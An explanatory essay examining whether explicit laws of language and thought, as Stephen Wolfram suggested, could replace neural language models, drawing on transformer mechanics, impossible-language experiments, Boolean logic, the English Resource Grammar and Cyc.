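# Could explicit laws of language and thought replace neural networks?

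## What is meant by "laws of language" and "laws of thought"?

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are neural networks, very large formulas whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure. The networks write fluent prose, answer questions and produce software, although their makers never gave them grammar rules or word definitions.

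In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stephen Wolfram argued in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* that the chatbot's success points to "laws of language" and "laws of thought" that nobody has yet written down (Wolfram, 2023). Wolfram, the computer scientist who designed the Wolfram Language and the question-answering site Wolfram|Alpha, thought that whoever wrote them down might be able to do what ChatGPT does without a neural network. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what counts as a law.

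### How a language model works

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which get a probability near zero. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the next probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". A chatbot generates answers the same way, since an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

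The same numbers can be used to score a model. If the real text continues "all the", the model gave that continuation a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Perplexity is the inverse of this probability, averaged over the N tokens in the text by taking the Nth root, or $P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$. Here N is 2 and the perplexity is about 1.72. A model that spread its probability evenly over four words would score 4, so perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. A lower perplexity is better. Cross-entropy is the same measure on a logarithmic scale, here about 0.78 bits per token.

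The probabilities come from a network of very simple units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. During training, the network runs on real text. At every token, an algorithm compares the predicted distribution with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The network that Wolfram described had 175 billion weights and needed at least that many calculations to produce a single token. The largest models now have many trillions of weights. Later rounds of training, which get a model to follow instructions or reason in steps, adjust the same weights, and the output is still a distribution over the next token.

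Most current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and simple neuron layers, which then process each token separately. For the token at position $i$, a head scores the relevance of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, converts the scores into shares $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and computes the mixture $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector derived from token $j$.

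Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", a head may give large shares to both "chicken" and "road", because the pronoun could refer to either. The ending "was too tired" would point to the chicken, and "was too wide" to the road. The scores depend on weights set during training, not on a programmed rule for pronouns. The network behind the first ChatGPT had 96 blocks of 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in all.

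### Explicit and implicit

An n-gram model is a far simpler kind of language model that a person can read. It uses a table of counts to predict each word from the previous word or few words. Jurafsky and Martin show such a table for 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, California. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. Anyone can check that entry, trace it to the sentences it came from, and change it. A transformer also gives "want" some probability after "I", but it computes that probability using the whole network rather than storing it in a single entry.

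An explicit law is a regularity stated in words, formulas or code that a person can read and a machine can apply. An implicit regularity is one that a network's behaviour follows although nobody has written it down. A printout of a network's 175 billion weights would not be an explicit law, because although a machine could apply the weights, no person could learn anything about English by reading them.

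Wolfram gives a small example of the difference. He trained transformers on balanced strings of parentheses. The rule for balance is short: reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones, and the two counts are equal at the end. A network with one attention block learned little of this rule. A network with two blocks and about 400,000 weights did better after about 10 million examples, but it still gave a 15% probability to a closing parenthesis where the string was already balanced. It also failed on long runs of opening parentheses.

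Here the explicit law is shorter, faster, more accurate and easier to understand than the network. But Wolfram started from the rule and trained the network on strings that obey it, so he knew in advance that a short rule existed, whereas nobody knows whether one exists for English.

### Wolfram's three claims

In the 2023 essay, Wolfram argues that human language must be simpler than it looks. It had always seemed a pinnacle of complexity, and some people suspected that producing it took more than a network of neurons, but a finite network of simple units now produces it rather well. He infers that training must have captured whatever makes language simple. The laws are "at best implicit" in the network, he writes, but explicit versions could do the same kinds of things in "vastly more direct, efficient—and transparent—ways".

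He puts this forward as a strong suspicion. He also grants that there may be nothing more to say than that meaningful text somehow appears once a network has 175 billion weights. The passage contains three separate claims:

1. Regularity: language, and the thinking behind it, are more regular than people believed.
2. Statement: people can state those regularities explicitly.
3. Replacement: the explicit statement can do the network's work, more efficiently and more transparently.

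Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so evidence of regularity in language or thought does not by itself show that explicit laws could replace a neural network.

A regularity can exist even if no one can state it. People and image networks both recognise cats reliably, so pictures of cats surely have something regular about them, but people asked how they do it can say little more than "pointy ears". All of language could be like this. Its regularities might consist of an enormous number of small dependencies between words, each with its exceptions, and the full list might be too long for anyone to write or read.

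Wolfram has since come fairly close to this view in the case of machine learning. His later essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* tells readers not to expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, only limited pockets in which a simpler account works. His reason is computational irreducibility, which is his term for when the outcome of a process can be found only by running its steps. Wolfram Media (2025), which published the book version, also says that the field may never yield a simple unifying theory. This makes it less likely that anyone will find laws of language just by inspecting a trained network, though linguists might still find them by studying language directly.

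A law can also be stated correctly and still be unable to replace a neural network, for example because it covers too little. We could work out from a complete grammar of English that "all", "the", "your" and "that" can each follow "So long and thanks for", but not that "all" has a probability of 0.44.

A law can also be complete but slow to apply. Rule 30, one of Wolfram's favourite examples, governs a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line, but the patterns it generates look random, and as far as anyone knows, the general way to find a distant row is to compute every row before it. A law of language like this would be short and readable, but running it might take at least as much computation as running the network.

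A set of rules can also be efficient without being transparent. A rule book with ten million clauses, each easy to understand, might run quickly on a computer, but no reader could predict what it would do with a new sentence. Anyone who proposes rules to replace a neural network has to show that they are both efficient and transparent.

### Four meanings of "law"

In logic, a law is a norm of correct reasoning. The usual example is the law of non-contradiction, ¬(p ∧ ¬p), which means that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. "Laws of thought" traditionally refers to laws of this kind, and George Boole used the phrase in the title of his 1854 book on logic. People often contradict themselves, but this doesn't refute the law, because it concerns how people ought to reason. For the same reason, the law cannot replace a language model, which has to assign realistic probabilities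 to the muddled things people actually write. A program could use the law to check a model's output.

Quantitative linguists use "law" to mean a statistical regularity, such as a pattern in word frequencies. In a large sample of English, "the" is normally the most common word, and frequency falls with rank along a fairly predictable curve (Zipf's law). Laws like this describe large amounts of text but constrain any particular sentence very little. Shuffling all the words of a novel leaves every word frequency unchanged, and when Wolfram picked words at random according to their frequencies, the result was nonsense.

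Perplexity gives an idea of how much a frequency law leaves out. For models trained on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal, word frequencies alone give a perplexity of 962 on new text from the same newspaper. Including the previous word lowers it to 170, and including the previous two lowers it to 109. This added context turns the simple frequency law into an n-gram table, which can generate text of a sort. But the table cannot grow much further. Wolfram calculates that 40,000 common words give 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples, and people have not written nearly enough text to estimate a probability for each of them.

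Grammarians instead mean a generative rule, which is a rule for building sentences. One such rule is that a sentence may consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Applying a set of these rules repeatedly produces sentences with phrases nested inside other phrases. The rules thus separate grammatical strings of words from ungrammatical ones.

Rules of syntax allow Wolfram's example "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish", which is grammatical but meaningless. He hopes that a semantic grammar, with rules about which kinds of concepts can combine, would exclude such sentences, though he points out that it would still allow "The elephant traveled to the Moon". Either kind of grammar could be part of a replacement for neural networks. But a grammar alone only specifies what a person can say, while a language model must also estimate how likely each continuation is.

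Finally, a law can be a mechanism, meaning a program that takes in text and produces the behaviour. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, was an early one. It matched what a user typed against hand-written patterns and turned the words around into a reply, in the manner of a psychotherapist. Jurafsky and Martin recount that people held very personal conversations with it, and that some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. Anyone can inspect every rule in ELIZA, and a computer needs nothing further to run it. That makes it the right kind of thing to replace a network, although it covers only a sliver of what a modern network does. (It also owed much of its effect to the goodwill of its users, which is a reason to be careful about judging any such program by how it impresses people.)

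Of these four, only a mechanism could replace a network by itself. The two known laws in Wolfram's essay are therefore slightly awkward examples for his purpose. English syntax is a set of generative rules, and Aristotle's syllogisms are norms, though Wolfram treats them more like a grammar, as patterns that reasonable sentences follow. Neither would produce the 0.44, however complete it was. To turn such laws into a program that could, someone would have to add the probabilities and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and most of the 175 billion weights may well be there to supply these.

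## Does the success of language models show that such laws exist?

Wolfram did not find laws of language inside ChatGPT. He inferred that they exist from the fact that such a network can write at all. The argument in his 2023 essay runs roughly like this:

1. A neural network of finite size writes meaningful text.
2. The network computes each token in a single pass through about 400 layers. It has no loops, and each neuron does its sum once per token.
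3. A network that people can train cannot carry out long irreducible computations.
4. Writing must therefore be "computationally shallower" than people thought.
5. Language must therefore have fairly simple regularities, which the network picked up in training and which people could state.

Step 3 rests on a trade-off between power and trainability. Training compresses examples by using the regularities they share, and an irreducible computation has none that training could use. In step 4, Wolfram concludes from ChatGPT's success that essays are easier to write than they looked. He is replying to people who saw ChatGPT write an essay and thought computers had suddenly become far more powerful. Computers could already do much deeper things, such as running Rule 30 row by row.

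### Learnable is not the same as statable

The argument's claim that language has regularities is well supported. The possible sequences of 20 words outnumber the particles in the universe, so no network can work by looking up stored continuations. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, gives an example of text that a program could not have written by only repeating its training text. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT for a short story explaining how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. The story was coherent, with a telepathic colony and an ant-built ship carrying miniature torpedoes, and a Google search found no match for anything after the fairy-tale opening.

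The move from step 4 to step 5 is much weaker, because depth measures only how many steps must follow one another, not how much information each step uses. Looking up a number in a phone book takes one step, but it requires the whole book because no short law gives the number. ChatGPT's network was 400 layers deep and used all 175 billion of its weights for every token.

English isn't a phone book, of course, since a phone book is no help with people it doesn't list and a network copes with new sentences. But it could still consist of countless small dependencies that each cover only some sentences. Some prominent AI researchers expect complex skills in general to be like this. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on software that spots pedestrians in images. If simple rules for that existed, he said,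 "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". (Futrell and Mahowald, who are linguists, think this too pessimistic about language.)

A thought experiment of Piantadosi's makes the best case for Wolfram. Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance $r$ or with its square. The physicist writes one formula that covers both options,

$$F(r,\alpha)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2},$$

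and fits $\alpha$ to measurements. If $\alpha$ comes out near 0, the data favour the inverse-square law, so fitting a parameter is a way of choosing between theories. But the physicist could have written the same formula as

$$F(r,\alpha)=\frac{\alpha(r-1)+1}{\log\left((e^r)^r\right)}.$$

This gives the same numbers, but it now takes some work to see which law $\alpha = 0$ stands for. Piantadosi considers a trained network a theory of language in this second form, with billions of weights in place of $\alpha$.

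The physicist's formula can be simplified because the physicist built it from two short laws. Nothing guarantees that a formula with 175 billion fitted numbers has a short equivalent, so we can't assume, as that picture does, that the law is already in the network and someone only has to simplify the algebra. Piantadosi himself writes in a postscript that many natural phenomena, such as the price of IBM shares or the path of one oxygen molecule, probably have no description simple enough for people to comprehend, and that language "might just be like that".

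### What the parentheses experiment adds

Wolfram's experiment with balanced parentheses also bears on step 5, though probably not in the way he intended. A program can check whether parentheses balance by keeping a count of those still open, which takes one step per symbol.

A network has the same number of layers however long the string is, and Wolfram's two-block network failed to match parentheses correctly once the strings got long enough. Training it on more than about 10 million examples seemed to make it worse. Even the full ChatGPT of early 2023, which had 96 blocks, had trouble matching parentheses in long sequences.

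He concludes that networks are too shallow for tasks that require explicit counting, and that they do well on English because it rarely requires any. A reader can usually guess what fits grammatically from nearby words and other hints. This is plausible. The network did badly on the parenthesis language, which has about the shortest law a language can have, but networks do well on English, which has no known short law. A network's success therefore seems to depend on how much it can predict from local hints, not on how short the law is.

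### Written reasoning and the "shallow" premise

The failure with parentheses also led Wolfram to predict that language models would manage Aristotle's syllogisms, which are common patterns in text, but fail at more sophisticated formal logic. He expected them to need outside tools such as Wolfram|Alpha for serious mathematics.

The prediction about logic has not held up. In 2026 language models proved major open theorems, some with proofs that a computer has checked line by line.

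Wolfram's essay already contains most of the explanation. A single pass through the network has no loops, but every token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, which Wolfram calls an "outer loop". Current models use this loop heavily. Before answering a hard question, they write out long working in which they try an approach, check it and start again. If one pass has 400 layers, 10,000 tokens of working allow for up to four million sequential layers of computation.

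A model that has to judge in one pass whether the parentheses in ((()()) are balanced may get it wrong. The network lacks a counter, but the model can use written text as one by writing down the number of unclosed parentheses after each symbol, which gives 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1. A single pass can easily compute each number because it depends only on the previous number and the next symbol. The last number isn't zero, so the string is unbalanced.

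Tools supply more steps of the same kind. The model writes a program, and other software runs it for as long as necessary and returns the output, which the model then reads as text. Wolfram was right to expect that networks would need ordinary computation from outside.

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation if it can write an unlimited number of tokens and store its numbers with unlimited precision. In tests, however, transformers fail to learn many artificial languages, including some from the simplest class that theorists study.

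For fluent prose, a narrower form of the "shallow" premise still holds: given the text so far, choosing a plausible next word takes no more than about 400 steps in a row. An essay of 1,000 tokens still takes 1,000 passes, so the outer loop contributes even here. Kallini and colleagues mention a similar idea, that theoretically weak kinds of computation may be enough for human language.

If a model needs a great many tokens of working to prove a theorem, its success is no evidence that proving theorems is shallow. The argument from success therefore doesn't apply to hard reasoning, which is much of what "laws of thought" would have to cover. Such laws could still exist, and could even be short, as Rule 30 is, but we would need other evidence for them.

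### Rule arrays

Wolfram's own later work raises a doubt about the other half of step 5, the idea that training picks up something simple. In his August 2024 essay, he simplified neural networks until he could draw everything that happens inside them. He calls the result a rule array.

A rule array is a grid of black and white cells. The top row is the input, and a rule sets the colour of each lower cell based on two or three cells in the row above. Rule 30 uses one rule for the entire grid, while a rule array can use either of two rules at each position. The choices of rule serve the same function as a network's weights.

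One task was to find an array in which the pattern that grows from a single black cell survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. The training method is very crude. A program picks a position at random, switches it to the other rule and runs the array again. It undoes the switch if the lifetime is now further from 50 and keeps it otherwise, then picks another position. Many switches bring no improvement, but occasionally one makes the lifetime jump, and eventually it reaches 50. In a similar run with a target of 30 steps, the program tried 1,705 switches, and 780 of them went into the final array.

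The same method works on tasks closer to ordinary machine learning. In one, a black cell in the top row marks a number $x$, and the array has to produce a black cell in the bottom row at the position for $f(x)$, where $f$ is a function with a few sudden jumps. After 50,000 random switches, Wolfram had an array that came close to computing $f$.

Wolfram could follow every cell in the finished arrays, but he still saw no "identifiable mechanism". Different runs gave different solutions, and most looked like complicated patterns that just happened to die at the right moment. For the 50-step task, he could construct a simple solution by hand, by placing a single copy of the second rule at a well-chosen spot, but random switching normally didn't find it. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were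 the stones available. In a trained system, the stones are pieces of irreducible behaviour, which even very simple programs produce in abundance.

This is why Wolfram expects no general narrative explanation of machine learning, only "pockets" of reducibility. Similarly, no shortcut predicts what every molecule in a gas will do, but the gas as a whole flows according to simple laws. Large networks also show regularities, such as error that often falls along a smooth curve during training. He is not sure that these regularities reveal anything about how a network processes information, though, and he thinks that forcing training to produce understandable solutions would take away much of its power.

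This evidence is suggestive at best. Rule arrays are tiny, and Wolfram trained most of them by random switching, whereas training a language model uses calculus to work out which way to move each weight. The method can matter. When he started from a uniform array and always made the one switch that helped most, the array followed a slow but quite mechanical route to a solution on the lifetime task, though the same method got stuck on the function task. He also judged the lack of mechanism by eye, and a pattern that looks like a mess may have a short description that nobody has spotted yet. He expects, but has not proved, that the arrays rely on irreducible processes.

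### Can both of Wolfram's positions be right?

In 2023 Wolfram wrote that ChatGPT had implicitly discovered laws, and in 2024 he wrote that trained systems mostly have no mechanism that anyone could describe. The two claims are logically compatible, because the laws are supposed to be laws of language, while the missing mechanism is inside the network. The 50-step task has a simple solution even though training doesn't find it. Similarly, English could have simple laws that no network contains in readable form.

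Another of his toy systems illustrates the same point. Wolfram built a minimal transformer out of elementary logical operations and trained it on a sine curve by making random changes to it. It then continued the sine wave far beyond the training data. The law behind that data can be written in a few symbols, whatever the transformer looks like inside. Wolfram holds both views, and in the notes to the 2024 essay he repeats that the success of language models suggests language has regularities that nobody has clearly identified.

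Still, the later essay removes much of the support for the earlier one. In 2023 Wolfram took successful training as a sign that there was something simple to find. In 2024 he reported that crude random switching can teach an array any function of yes-or-no inputs that the array is able to represent, tidy or not, and that the solutions are bulkier than the smallest possible ones. If training can learn nearly anything, its success with English is little evidence that English is simple. That success does show that English has regularities of some kind, though this was never in doubt. Training can cover all eight cases of a function of three yes-or-no inputs, but a language model needs regularities to handle sentences that were not in its training data.

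Explicit laws of language might turn out to be pockets of reducibility. Futrell and Mahowald defend a similar view, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a "real pattern". Beliefs are one example. Probably nothing in a person's head consistently corresponds to the belief that the moon is not made of cheese, yet attributing beliefs to people is a good way to predict what they do. Rules of grammar could similarly explain much about language without matching any single mechanism in a brain or a network. They would still be good laws, but too incomplete to replace a network by themselves.

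### The dispute over impossible languages

All of this assumes that a network's success tells us something about language. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), published weeks after Wolfram's essay, argued that it does not. Noam Chomsky, the linguist who made generative grammar central to his field, and his co-authors hold that people are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages a child can learn. They wrote that ChatGPT has no such limits and learns "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

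An impossible language is one that breaks the supposed limits, for example by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. On this view, the rules of human languages refer to phrases, never to counted positions. In a letter that Piantadosi quotes, Chomsky compared language models to a physicist's theory that consists of the words "Anything goes", which covers every law of nature but also everything impossible.

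If that were right, Wolfram's argument would fail, because a learner that did equally well on everything could not be used to find what is regular about anything. Piantadosi replies that no such learner exists. Once trained, a model performs one specific computation, and even before training every design favours some patterns over others. In theory a plain three-layer network can approximate any computable function, yet it is poor at predicting text. The designs that came just before the transformer were also poor at it, though less so, and engineers kept the designs that worked on human language.

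The claim about equal facility rested on a single experiment. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020) partly reversed or otherwise scrambled English text, then taught networks verb agreement in it. Julie Kallini found the study in August 2023, when she was a new graduate student at Stanford, according to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025). Mitchell and Bowers had used an older type of network, and she decided to test the claim on a modern one.

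#### The experiments of Kallini and colleagues

Kallini and colleagues made a copy of a collection of English texts for each impossible language, distorting each copy in a different way. They then trained small transformers from scratch on every copy, using the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They repeated each training five times from different random starting points.

The distortions ranged from severe to mild. One shuffled the tokens of every sentence at random. Another used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so all five-token sentences, for example, were reordered in the same way. Others shuffled tokens within windows of three, five or ten, or reversed all or part of the sentence. The mildest changed only verbs. It replaced the ending of a present-tense verb with a marker for singular (S) or plural (P) and moved the marker four places to the right, as in "They clean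 his very messy books P". In the control version, the marker came directly after the verb.

Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the window shuffles, where wider windows gave higher perplexity. The reversed versions were much closer to their control, and the differences for the displaced markers were "quite minimal".

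The team measured the markers' surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to a token. Correctly placed markers had the lowest surprisal in the control version, so the counting rules were harder to learn. The models still learned them, and did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words.

In a final experiment, the team looked for where a network stores whether the subject is singular or plural. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the plural version, and checked whether the model now predicted the plural marker P. In all the models, the information stays at the subject's position for about three layers and then moves to the position just before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others.

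Kallini and colleagues believe the preference for English comes from information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to appear close together.

#### Replies and follow-ups

Other groups soon disputed the result. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) ran the same kind of test on nine languages, with six distortions of each. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal did so in only two. Difficulty depended more on the language than on whether it had been distorted. Russian and Italian were harder than every distorted version of the other seven. Ziv and colleagues admit that they split text into tokens differently and used other training settings, and that such choices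 could reverse the results. They reply that a real preference for human language shouldn't depend on these choices, which seems fair.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object to how people interpret the positive results. They argue that a random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and that the fixed shuffles amount to many random languages at once, one for each sentence length, which any theory would predict are hard to learn. For them, the important result is that models learn several impossible languages almost as easily as English. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, go further and call the models "useless for linguistics". They point to brain scans in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in language, responds differently to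 impossible rules.

Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 study, answer that every distorted version in the study was harder to learn than English. They also argue that linguists can learn from a model even if it doesn't fail on impossible languages. It isn't clear that people fail on them. Futrell and Mahowald note that participants in one of the brain-scan studies learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

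Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed list of impossible languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking in the Kallini study arbitrary, and points out that without comparisons with people it is hard to know whether a model rejects the same things they do. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that small GPT-2 models learn natural and impossible languages with different efficiency. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose a research programme of altering the models, for instance by limiting their nearly perfect memory for long stretches of text, to see which changes bring the models' preferences closer to the patterns of human languages.

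Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, stress that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than a model reads. Piantadosi accepts this, but he cites work in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words already encoded most features of syntax and semantics. The rest of a large model's training seems to teach it other things, such as facts about the world, which would mean that most of what it learns is not grammar.

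Much of this dispute is about children, and Wolfram doesn't need to settle it. He needs laws that generate human text, but people don't have to be born with them. For example, nobody speaks reversed English, but any explicit law of English becomes a law of reversed English if one adds "then reverse the sentence". A network that learns both equally well is therefore not evidence against his view.

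The fixed shuffles are a harder case. A short program can produce them from English by counting the tokens in a sentence and rearranging them with a random-number generator that starts from a fixed seed (84, in one version). The law of that language is hardly any longer than the law of English, yet the models did much worse on it. The parentheses raised the same problem. How easily networks learn a language seems to depend on whether the clues are nearby, and a language can have many nearby clues without having a short law.

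## How far did hand-written rules of language and reasoning get?

People began trying to write down laws of language and thought about 2,300 years ago, long before neural networks existed. Their attempts are more direct evidence on Wolfram's question than a trained network is, because hand-written rules are explicit from the start, so anyone can count them and measure what they cover. The two largest modern attempts are a grammar of English and a store of common-sense facts, each built over decades.

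### From the syllogism to algebra

A syllogism is an argument whose form alone makes it valid. If all humans are animals and all animals are mortal, then all humans are mortal, and the argument is still valid with any other three terms. Aristotle used four forms of statement (all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, some A are not B) and worked out which pairs yield a conclusion. With his system, a person can check an argument without knowing anything about its subject. But someone first has to put the argument into those four forms, and most of what people say doesn't fit them.

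Leibniz wanted to extend this to all reasoning. His plan, which he began to describe in 1666, had two parts. The "universal characteristic" would be a written language with a sign for every simple concept, and the sign for a complex concept would show which simple concepts make up that concept. The "calculus of reasoning" would be a set of rules for computing with these signs. In a sketch from 1679, he used numbers as the signs. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", which he defined as a rational animal, is 6, and "all humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Errors of fact would still be possible, but every other error would be a mistake in calculation.

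Leibniz thought that a few selected men could finish the project in five years. By 1706 he doubted that he would ever be able to carry it out, and in 1714 he complained that people paid his general algebra no more attention than they would a dream. To use the calculus, someone has to decide which concepts are simple and then define all the others in terms of them. Leibniz never produced a working table of such definitions, even for a small part of human knowledge.

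In George Boole's 1854 algebra, a letter stands for a class of things, and $xy$ stands for the things in both $x$ and $y$. The number 1 stands for everything under discussion, 0 for nothing, and $1-x$ for everything outside $x$. The things that are both $x$ and $x$ are simply $x$, so $xx = x$. Boole rearranges this to get $x(1-x)=0$, which means that nothing is both $x$ and not $x$ (the law of non-contradiction).

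"All humans are animals" becomes $h = ha$, because picking out the animals among the humans leaves all the humans. Similarly, "all animals are mortal" becomes $a = am$. The syllogism is then a substitution:

$$h = ha = h(am) = (ha)m = hm$$

The result, $h = hm$, means that all humans are mortal. Each step swaps equals for equals, so a machine can do it.

The algebra also covers arguments that Aristotle's system can't. For example, if no square that is a quadrangle is a rhombus that is a rectangle, then no quadrangle that is a square is a rectangle that is a rhombus. Aristotle's statements have only two terms each, so his rules can't split a compound term like "square that is a quadrangle" into its parts. Boole writes both statements as the same product of four letters, in a different order, set equal to 0. But a person still has to supply the premises, and the algebra derives consequences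 from them whether they are true or false.

By the "laws of thought" in his book's title, Boole meant laws of the mind. Most logicians now find the phrase dated. It usually refers to three principles: identity (everything is what it is), non-contradiction, and excluded middle (every statement is either true or not true). Gottlob Frege argued influentially that logic is not about psychology at all. The three principles also turned out to have no special status. In *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead derive non-contradiction and excluded middle as two theorems among more than a hundred, and no workable logic could have the three as its only axioms. Some logicians reject one or another of them. Intuitionistic logic, for example, does without excluded middle. (Later candidates for a law of thought, such as the rules of probability, allow for degrees of belief.)

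### The English Resource Grammar

The English Resource Grammar (ERG) is a grammar of English that a computer can apply. The linguist Dan Flickinger and his colleagues have been writing it since 1993. Flickinger (2024), in *Implementing a theory at scale*, counts 300 rules for building phrases, 1,400 types of word and a dictionary of 45,000 entries. Verbs alone have 470 types, each specifying what a verb of that type can combine with. Oepen and Flickinger (2019), in *The ERG at MRP 2019*, estimate that the grammar and its collection of hand-checked analyses had taken more than 30 person-years by then.

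Given the sentence "We saw a man with a telescope", the parser looks up each word and finds, among other things, that "saw" can be a verb that takes an object. It then tries to join neighbouring pieces. One rule joins "a" and "man" into a noun phrase, and another joins "saw" to that phrase as its object. The parser keeps every phrase it can build and continues until some phrase covers the whole sentence. If none does, it rejects the sentence.

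The rules can allow more than one analysis of a sentence. In "We saw a man with a telescope", the phrase "with a telescope" can attach to "saw a man", so that we used the telescope, or to "a man", so that he had it. Both analyses obey every rule. Adding "in the park" raises the number of analyses to five, a third such phrase raises it to 14, and a fourth raises it to 42. Words with several meanings multiply the total further. Oepen and Flickinger mention sets of hundreds or thousands of analyses for a single sentence.

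The rules can't choose among these, so the team added statistics. Annotators picked out the intended analysis of each sentence in a large collection, and a program used their choices to fit a ranking model. Such a model gives an analysis $t$ of a sentence $s$ the probability

$$P(t\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(t)\right)}{\sum_{t'}\exp\left(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(t')\right)},$$

where $f_i(t)$ counts how often some feature occurs in the analysis, such as one rule applying inside another, and $\lambda_i$ is a fitted weight. The sum in the denominator runs over all the analyses that the grammar allows. So even this very explicit system relies on numbers from data to decide what a sentence most likely means.

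#### How much English it covers

The ERG began as a grammar for narrow domains, such as conversations about scheduling meetings. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus* (2004), Baldwin, Bender and colleagues tested it on open text. It had entries for every word in only 32% of the strings. It parsed 57% of those and produced a correct analysis for 83% of the parsed strings, so about 15% of all the strings got a correct analysis. Since then the team has added words, rules and a statistical tool that guesses the type of an unknown word.

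The grammar's 2025 release parses 94% of reasonably well-edited English, according to *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025). In a test on one section of the Wall Street Journal, Flickinger found that the grammar parsed about 98% of sentences of up to 20 words, but only about 73% (58 of 80) of those with 41 to 70 words.

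These figures count a sentence as parsed if the grammar returns any analysis, even a wrong one. Flickinger (2018), in *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution*, also gives the share of sentences for which an annotator found a correct analysis. An older version of the grammar parsed 92% of sentences in Wikipedia articles, and annotators confirmed a correct analysis for 80%. Four years later the confirmed share was 89%, though part of the gain came from a better annotation tool.

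Researchers now also use the ERG to compare human and model writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran it on news paragraphs by New York Times journalists and six language models, and found that the journalists differed more from one another than from the models. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* with newer models that had extra training to follow instructions. These models used a narrower range of constructions than either the journalists or the older models, and their sentences were easier to parse with the ERG. An explicit grammar can therefore describe much of what networks write. It can also generate sentences, but only from a logical formula for their meaning, which has to come from somewhere else.

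The work isn't finished, and it has to start again for each language. In *The DELPH-IN Grammary*, Bond and Flickinger (2026) present 23 such grammars for 17 languages, only some with broad coverage, and stress how much expertise and maintenance they require.

### Cyc

Deciding what to say takes knowledge of the world, and Cyc is the largest attempt to write that knowledge down by hand. Its founder, Doug Lenat, had first tried to get machines to find rules by themselves. His early programs made promising discoveries in mathematics but then stopped making progress, and he concluded that a machine needs a lot of common sense before it can learn on its own. In 1984 he and his team began writing that common sense in formal logic.

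The entries are things too obvious for any encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, you can't remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) adds that an apple falls if you let go of it. Given the rule about eating and the fact that Fred is having lunch, a program can infer that Fred is awake, and it can show which rule it used. (Some people do eat while sleepwalking, so even this rule has exceptions.)

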